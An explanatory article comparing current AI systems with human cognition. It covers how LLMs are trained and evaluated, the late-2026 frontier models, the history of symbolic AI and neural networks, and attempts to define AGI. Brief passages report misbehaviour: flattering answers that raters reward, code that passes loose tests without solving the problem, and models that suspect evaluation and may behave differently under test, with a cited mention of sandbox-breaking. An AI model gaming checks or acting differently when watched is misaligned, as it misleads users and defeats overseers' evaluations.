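# What current AI can and cannot do compared with human cognition

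## How current AI systems are built and tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising objects, holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Human cognition is the mental abilities people use for those tasks: perception, language, reasoning, learning, memory, attention and judging what one knows. Researchers compare the two by giving machines and people the same tasks and scoring the results. In most recent comparisons, the machine is a large language model or a system built around one.

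A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to be useful. A neural network is a calculation in many layers, and its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. In deep learning, software adjusts these weights little by little to reduce the error on data. Symbolic AI, the older approach, relied on rules and logic that people wrote by hand. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or chemistry into an LLM, so whatever it can do with either comes from training.

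### Predicting the next token

Developers start with a very large body of text and computer code. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The token that actually comes next in the document serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

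The error measure, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If a document begins "The kettle began to" and continues with "boil", and the network gave "boil" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At the output, this raises the score for "boil" in proportion to 0.75, the difference between its probability and 1, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

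Learning to predict text can produce more than imitation, because some text is hard to predict without doing the work that produced it. For example, the correct continuation of "47 × 36 =" is 1,692, and a network that can multiply will predict those digits better than one that has only learned what arithmetic tends to look like. One of the main disputes about these networks is how often they compute an answer and how often they rely on its resemblance to what they have seen.

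The average loss over a text is also called log-perplexity, and developers use it to track progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, kept out of training. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then past 45%. Pachocki argues that each of these small steps brought abilities that nobody had specified or could have foreseen from the loss alone. Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss cannot reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Figures from different developers are also not directly comparable, because developers test on different text and split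 it into tokens differently.

### The transformer

Most current LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and each layer uses a mechanism called attention to revise that list with information from the tokens before it. The layer calculates three shorter lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token available to it to get a match score, then rescales the scores to keep them moderate. It converts the rescaled scores into proportions that add up to one and blends the tokens' values in those proportions. For example, rescaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

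In "Maria gave Tom the keys because he had asked for them", a layer processing "them" might draw most heavily on "keys". Training sets the weights that produce each token's queries and keys, so no programmer decides which words should match. After the blending, a small network processes each token's list of numbers separately and passes the result to the next layer. "Attention" here means a weighted average and is only loosely related to attention in psychology.

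A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. TecAdmin's release roundup, *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current top model. Text affects the output only while it is in the window. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed once it is in use, so conversations don't change them. The knowledge in Fable 5.2's weights ends at June 2026.

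### Human feedback and checkable answers

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, and then on human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. The difference between two answers' scores is meant to match how often people prefer one to the other. In the standard formula, an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.

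Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method's weakness is that it rewards what raters like, and raters sometimes prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one.

For some tasks a program can replace the rater, for example by checking a maths answer against the known solution or by running tests on code. The developer has the model attempt the same problem many times and rewards the attempts that succeed. If a right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. One common scheme subtracts this average from each reward, so right attempts count for +0.75 and wrong ones for −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Attempts that set out intermediate steps, check them and go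 back on mistakes tend to succeed more often, so training makes these habits more common without anyone having to demonstrate them. An LLM trained this way to write out its steps before answering is called a reasoning model.

The quality of the checker limits the quality of the training. A checker that checks only the final answer also rewards correct answers reached by faulty steps, and loose tests will pass code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. No such checker exists for essays or business plans, which may partly explain why current systems perform far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy.

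### What written-out reasoning adds

A transformer normally puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gets around this limit by spreading the work over many tokens. To multiply 47 by 36, the model can first produce 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then the sum. Each partial result becomes part of the text, so attention can use it in later steps. The extra tokens take time and cost money, and developers often let users choose how many to use. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists four thinking levels for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model. TecAdmin notes that reasoning is always on in Fable 5.2. The written steps help people follow what a model is doing, but they are output like any other text and may not accurately describe the calculation inside the network.

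Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from everything after it. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates the abilities and the later techniques mostly draw them out. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, have examined his figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows a fit in which OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

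The slow stretch is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all gains in capability come from pretraining. Reasoning models appeared in the middle of it, and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of business use, describes them as central to the past two years' gains. Pachocki himself grants that chain of thought drastically raises capability without lowering the loss. Still, reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and a model must be pretrained well enough to produce them.

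### From model to agent

An LLM on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a terminal, and the software that makes this possible is called the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format (to run a file, say), the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The model then produces its next output using that result, and the loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

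A model fixing a bug this way might search for the relevant file, edit it, run a test, get an error message and edit the file again. When the model works on a graphical interface, the harness sends it screenshots and carries out the clicks. InfoQ (2026) described GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as using such interfaces to fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software. Long tasks can exceed the context window, so many harnesses condense earlier steps or keep notes in files. Others run several agents at once. Google, for example, has a preview feature that coordinates a team of agents from a single prompt.

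Researchers test a model in a particular harness at a particular reasoning setting. Changing the harness may change the score even if the weights stay the same.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system passed. Comparing a system with humans also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks.

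Benchmark scores vary by chance more than many headlines suggest. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a system that scores 74% may be no better. The number of attempts allowed, and how many must succeed, matters even more. A system with a 50% chance of solving each task on each independent try will solve about 94% of tasks at least once in four tries, but only about 6% on all four.

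Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers collect pretraining data from papers, forums and code repositories, where benchmark questions circulate. If a model can really solve half the items and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the rest, it will score 60%. Testers can keep the items secret, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Testers can also write new items after the model's training data ends, or change the names and numbers in old ones to see whether the score drops. Even with uncontaminated training data, an agent with a browser may find the answers during the test.

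Even a clean score can be a poor guide to usefulness. In a study of business use, OpenAI grouped the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, by department. It then compared the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on each department's tasks with the growth in that department's share of requests sent to frontier models. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation and, with so few departments, could be due to chance. OpenAI interprets this to mean that benchmarks may help forecast use but leave out much of what drives it.

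The reception of GPT-6.2 in November supports this. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, despite impressive benchmark results, early testers complained of the model getting stuck in unproductive loops and stopping tasks too soon. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. In *AI #197*, the commentator Mowshowitz found the model intelligent but in many ways a step back in usefulness.

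Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Anthropic found that its newest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same article explains that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a biology request, Anthropic serves a response from an older model, Opus 5, so a tester who overlooks the switch may attribute Opus 5's answers to Fable 5.2.

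### The frontier models of early December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Three American companies released new ones within ten days in November 2026. The release dates below come from TecAdmin's roundup, and the last column is based on the companies' own descriptions.

| Model | Developer | Released | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | The hardest technical problems |
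| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | Long projects and deep research |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 12 November | Fast everyday coding and agent work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | The hardest projects |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | Everyday work at lower cost |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | Coding and research at speed |

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google calls Carbon its most powerful model. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

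All of these are closed, meaning customers use them over the internet and cannot download the weights. The newest notable release, Amazon's Ergo, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. It came out on 1 December with 1.1 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that Amazon built it for coding agents and professional work. Nvidia has also announced an open-weight family, Nemotron 4, but Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that the first of those models will not arrive until early 2027.

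## How today's techniques grew out of earlier ones

Current AI systems grew out of two research traditions, symbolic AI and neural networks, both of which were under way by the late 1950s. Symbolic AI dominated the field until the mid-1990s, and neural networks overtook it after 2012.

### Symbols and search

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in formal logic. They gave it the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and it proved 38. It chose its steps with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but can fail.

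Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS) of 1957, separated the problem-solving method from the facts about a particular subject. The method, means-ends analysis, compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference and picks an action that reduces it. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, illustrates the method with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A solution must have the form "X = some expression". The CX on the right is one difference from that form, so the program subtracts CX from both sides. It then subtracts B from both sides and divides by (A − C), which leaves X alone on the left. GPS also solved small puzzles, such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without ever leaving the missionaries outnumbered.

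Two decades of such work led the pair to propose the physical symbol system hypothesis, that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that combines physical patterns (symbols) into larger structures and can create, change, copy and destroy those structures. A structure stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some structures must also stand for processes the system can carry out.

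"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence of the human range. A system with it can act in any real situation in a way that serves its ends and fits its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They offered both claims as an empirical hypothesis that could prove false.

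LLMs make the "necessary" half of the hypothesis hard to judge. They run on digital computers, so they are symbol systems at the level of bits. But so is every other program, and on that reading the hypothesis has almost no content. No single weight in an LLM stands for a dog or a verb. To defend the more interesting reading, someone would have to show that the network's activity contains structures that work as symbols.

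### Where hand-written programs stopped

The first obstacle was combinatorial explosion. If every position offers B options, looking D steps ahead means examining B^D sequences. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the next six moves can be played in about 1.8 billion ways. A heuristic that keeps only the three best-looking moves at each step cuts this to 729, but looking 20 moves ahead this way still means examining about 3.5 billion sequences. Newell and Simon acknowledged that heuristics usually postpone the explosion rather than prevent it. In 1976 they could name only a few programs that worked at a professional level, while programs for chess and some kinds of theorem-proving had reached the level of a competent amateur.

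Expert systems, which spread in the 1970s and 1980s, relied on specialists' knowledge, which their builders gathered in interviews and wrote down as if–then rules. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, had about 450 of them. Under one rule, roughly, if a bacterium stains gram-positive, is round and grows in clumps, it is probably staphylococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN adds 0.4 of the remaining doubt, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The program did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors.

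Systems like MYCIN worked well within their subject but failed abruptly outside it. Getting rules from specialists was slow, and large rule bases were hard to maintain. Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to fix the abrupt failures by writing down common-sense knowledge. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes Cyc's results as rather unimpressive for the huge resources it consumed, and adds that stored knowledge is of little use without a mechanism for applying it to real problems.

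Attempts to build that mechanism ran into the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to prove by logic that a person who looks up a phone number and dials it will end up talking to someone. The proof failed because their premises didn't guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book. People take this for granted, but a logical system can use only what its premises imply. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined the frame problem as how to avoid stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that might change, a programmer might need 100,000 such statements.

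In planning programs of the 1970s, each action listed what it changed, and the program treated everything else as unchanged. This works when the programmer can list every effect, as in a puzzle. That is harder in an ordinary kitchen, where moving a tray also moves the cups on it and may knock over the milk. Philosophers took up a broader version of this problem, asking how a thinker can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant without checking them one by one.

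### Dreyfus's objections

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised the question of relevance four years before McCarthy and Hayes. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he used betting on horses as an example. A program could weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and such facts occasionally decide the race. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that excluded unusual facts in advance would sometimes lose to an intelligent person. He argued that people keep such possibilities at the fringe of consciousness without having to list them.

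He saw two further problems. The first is that a program that must separate essential facts from inessential ones needs a planning program to do the sorting, which in turn needs its own way of telling what is essential, and so on without end. The second is that a word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled, so a program that has to make each word exact before using it gets stuck in a circle. People avoid this because they tolerate ambiguity and make a meaning only as precise as the occasion requires.

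Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and said what sort of program could handle each.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Suitable program |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Lists and decision trees |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Exact procedures or limited search |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, hard theorems | Search with heuristics, with small success |
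| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | None |

The record at the time supported Dreyfus. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program in 35 moves. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system. Dreyfus also pointed out that Hao Wang's program had proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes without using heuristics. AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT answered at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which disputes, among other things, the claim that Simon had hidden the difficulties. Papert also arranged a chess match in which a newer program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus.

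Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules but wrong about digital computers. He thought progress on non-formal activities would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine, yet digital computers now translate languages and recognise distorted pictures. They do this by simulating a system that processes information less rigidly, which Dreyfus granted was possible in principle. He dismissed the approach because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. Deep learning doesn't need those equations, because training finds workable weights, and computers are now vastly faster. A transformer also avoids his circle of meanings, because each layer only revises the previous layer's result, so no word needs a final meaning before work on the others can start.

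### Networks that learn from examples

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When the perceptron gets a training example wrong, its learning rule shifts the weights towards the right answer. If any set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, this procedure will find one. Perceptrons could learn to tell simple shapes apart without anyone writing a rule for each shape.

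For some tasks no such weights exist. Exclusive-or is the smallest example: the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the proof takes two lines:

- Inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t.
- Inputs (0,0) and (1,1) must give 0, so t ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t ≤ 2t, which contradicts the line above.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied such limits thoroughly in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and interest in neural networks fell. An extra layer removes this particular limit. One unit can detect "at least one input is 1" and another "both inputs are 1", and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers knew this, but they had no good way to train the middle units, because the training examples specify only the final output.

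Backpropagation provided a way to train networks with several layers. It replaces the abrupt threshold of earlier artificial neurons with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the error by a small amount that can be calculated. It then uses the chain rule to pass the error back from the output through each layer, as in the training of LLMs. Several people had found versions of the method before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group was using it to read handwritten digits. Most larger problems required more data and computing power than researchers had, and critics objected that such networks had no built-in way to recombine the parts they had learned.

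The ImageNet contest of 2012 changed most researchers' minds about neural networks. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and had to assign new ones to 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network of about 60 million weights for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed visual features. The network used existing basic methods and succeeded mainly because of more data, faster hardware and some improvements in training. It could only choose among the 1,000 categories, and it needed hundreds of labelled examples of each.

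### Search with learned judgement

In 1976 Newell and Simon thought that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. They pointed out that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, and estimated that masters instead recognise about 50,000 patterns. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that its engineers had built with help from grandmasters.

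The same approach didn't work for Go because a typical turn offers around 250 moves and nobody could write a good formula for scoring positions. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned to judge both moves and positions. Its policy network estimates the probability that a strong player would choose each legal move, so the search can focus on fewer moves. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search needn't continue to the end of the game.

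The search repeatedly walks down the tree of possible moves. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P its probability from the policy network, N the number of visits to the position, n the number of times the search has tried this move, and c a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.40 that the search has tried 60 times gets 0.57. A move with Q = 0.45 and P = 0.10 and only four tries gets 0.65, so the search looks at the neglected move next. After many such walks the program plays the move it has visited most.

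AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. DeepMind rated it 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. Without search, the same network was still strong, at 3,055, but search added more than 2,000 points. Training and search both depended on exact rules and a clear winner, which let a program play millions of practice games but are rare outside games.

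### Three ways to stack three blocks

A small task shows how these approaches differ. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C.

A rule-based planner starts with facts such as "C is on A" and "nothing is on B". It has one action, moving a block, which requires that nothing is on the block and nothing is on its destination. Suppose the goals are to put A on B and B on C. A simple planner that handles one goal at a time has to undo its work whichever goal it starts with. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to put B on C. If it puts B on C first, both blocks are on top of A. A planner that searches whole sequences can solve the problem in three moves, putting C on the table, B on C, and A on B. This search is easy because three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million. The plan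 is certain to work if the facts are right and the actions do what the rules specify. If a block slips, the planner's list of facts becomes false, and nothing in the rules will correct it.

A learned policy is a network that takes in camera images and outputs commands to the robot's motors, many times a second. Developers can train it on recordings of people stacking blocks, or by reinforcement learning with a reward for a finished tower. At the start, the reward alone provides very little to learn from. If a robot moving at random gets each of the three moves right once in 100 tries, it completes the tower once in a million, so developers add demonstrations or rewards for partial progress. A good policy can tighten the robot's grip when a block starts to slip, although nobody has programmed a rule about slipping. But if it was trained only with all three blocks on the table, it may fail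 when C is sitting on A.

An LLM can go from a request in ordinary English to a plan, or to a short program such as:

```
place("C", "table")
place("B", "C")
place("A", "B")
```

Here `place` is a routine that somebody else must supply, often a learned policy. The LLM needs no special training for blocks, and the user can change the goal by changing the sentence. However, the LLM's steps are not guaranteed to be in the right order. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested LLMs on block-stacking problems. GPT-4 solved about a third in 2023, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 98% in 2024. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but left the logic unchanged, o1-preview's score fell to 53%. Renaming does not affect a rule-based planner. Both models are now long out of date, so the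 scores are better evidence of how the methods differ than of what current LLMs can do.

Developers can also combine an LLM, a planner and a learned policy. The LLM translates the request into formal goals, the planner finds or checks the sequence of actions, and the policy moves the robot arm.

### Moravec's paradox

Picking up the blocks is the hard part of stacking them for a robot. The roboticist Hans Moravec generalized this point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Newell and Simon had similarly reported in 1976 that programs that had to see, hear or move around came nowhere near the human level, while those for some formal games matched good amateurs.

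Moravec explained the difficulty of programming perception and movement mainly by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are bad at it, so a machine has less to match. Seeing and grasping also happen outside awareness. Someone who solves an equation can describe the steps for a programmer to copy, but nobody can describe how they recognise a face. Perception requires a lot of calculation too. Newell and Simon attributed part of the human advantage to the eye and ear, which process a great many signals at once.

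The point about awareness explains the history best. It implies that writing rules by hand should be hard and learning from examples much easier, and image recognition did improve rapidly once researchers stopped writing the rules. The evolutionary argument alone implies that recognising objects should have remained hard. A shortage of data may explain much of what still holds robots back, since the web is full of text and photographs but has very few records of how hard to squeeze an egg. Moravec's paradox is a generalisation from striking cases, and nobody has tested it on a representative sample of tasks.

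### The bitter lesson and the case for hybrids

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a blunter conclusion from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a general method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually overtakes those programs. He named two such methods, search and learning. Deep Blue's search succeeded even though Newell and Simon had expected brute force to fail, the 2012 network beat hand-designed visual features, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessor without human games.

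The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The designers of the ImageNet network, for example, had made it convolutional, which meant that it looked for the same patterns in every part of a picture and didn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People had also labelled all the photographs. LLMs are an awkward case for Sutton too, because they use enormous amounts of computing power to absorb knowledge that people wrote down. Sutton made this point himself in a 2025 interview, and suggested that systems learning from their own experience might overtake LLMs.

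Supporters of neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic, have a stronger reply in mathematics. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given facts. If it gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, the language model might add the midpoint of the base, which lets the engine show that the two halves of the triangle match. A rule-based program has little to guide its choice among the endless points it could add. DeepMind trained the language model on 100 million computer-generated examples, so it didn't need human proofs. On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine alone solved 14, the engine with hand-written heuristics 18, and the full system 25. The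 average gold medallist solved 25.9. The engine alone could therefore achieve more than half of the full system's score, and learned suggestions added more than hand-written heuristics did.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. In training, it is rewarded only for proofs the checker accepts. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker. This looks like another case of the bitter lesson, except that human experts had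 to check the proofs, which Lean would have done automatically.

Current practice favours Sutton on where a system's knowledge comes from, since LLMs contain nothing like MYCIN's hand-written rules. Much of the software around the model supports the hybrid side. When an agent runs code, queries a database or submits a proof to a checker, it relies on a program with exact, human-written rules, and similar programs score answers during training. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for hybrids for decades, counts LLMs that call code as neuro-symbolic systems. That's fair, but the symbolic parts are mostly general tools such as Python and Lean, which Sutton has little reason to object to. The stronger view that developers must build symbolic machinery into the network itself has less support.

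Newell and Simon defined solving a problem as generating candidates until one passes a test. Hybrids of neural networks and conventional software work similarly. In a coding agent, the LLM generates the candidates and ordinary software tests them. Hybrids have done best in mathematics, programming and games, where people can write a test that a computer can run.

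## What it means to match human cognition

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through far more positions than any grandmaster could. It matched human players in results but not in method, and people who claim that a machine "matches human cognition" often don't say which they mean. Most attempts to measure general ability compare results. Cognitive scientists tend to care more about method, or at least about whether a machine gives the same answers as people, including the same mistakes.

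A task is a specific piece of work with a way of scoring it, such as repeating a list of seven digits. An ability is whatever lets someone do well on a range of related tasks, so a person who is good at repeating digits should also be good at repeating nonsense words. Researchers observe scores on tasks and infer abilities from them, and they can wrongly conclude that an ability is present or absent.

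### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed" even though they know that the past tense is "swam". They also get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away", which follows the rules of English but overloads short-term memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence in the language.

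Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall and drop toys only because their hands are clumsy. Psychologists can also use the distinction to confirm a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

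Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that machines deserve the same care, and collected cases in which a fairer test had changed the conclusion about image-recognition networks. These networks can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but the network changes its answer from "cat" to "dog". People may not notice the alteration because the human eye misses it. When Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the retina in front of the networks, an alteration that still fooled the networks also made the cat look doglike to people who saw it briefly.

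Some tests put the machine at a disadvantage. Certain networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of stripes as a crossword puzzle. A person would call it stripes, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of the same labels, the people's choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. In other cases, a fair test needs different materials for people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces. This apparently fundamental difference disappeared when Funke and colleagues selected the pieces by testing a network instead of people, because the network's accuracy then collapsed too.

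Some failures remain even when the comparison with people is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. Differences in eyesight didn't explain the result, and people had no more answers to choose from than the networks did. Firestone concluded that those networks, which are now long out of date, really lacked something that people have.

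A right answer can also be misleading. In multiple-choice reading tests, "All above choices are correct" is often the right option. Liu and Ding (2025) point out in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that models trained on such tests learn to prefer this option even when it is wrong. A model with this habit can score well without using the passage. One way to check for this is to delete the passage and see whether the score stays above chance.

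Another approach is to change a problem's wording but keep its logic, as in the block-stacking test where new names nearly halved o1-preview's score. The model may have relied on familiar words, or it may have had the ability but the unfamiliar words made the task harder. People also find logic harder when the content is strange, so the researchers would need human scores on both versions to know how much of the drop is specific to the model.

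### A score from ten domains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. To measure this, the paper uses categories of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests.

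The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how people's scores rise and fall together. People with large vocabularies tend to know a lot of history, but vocabulary is less closely linked to the ability to rotate shapes in the mind. Many studies using this method have produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

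Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of ten broad domains 10 points and divided these among narrower abilities.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
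| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hear whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text; react to a colour; move a mouse | 3 | 3 |
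| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

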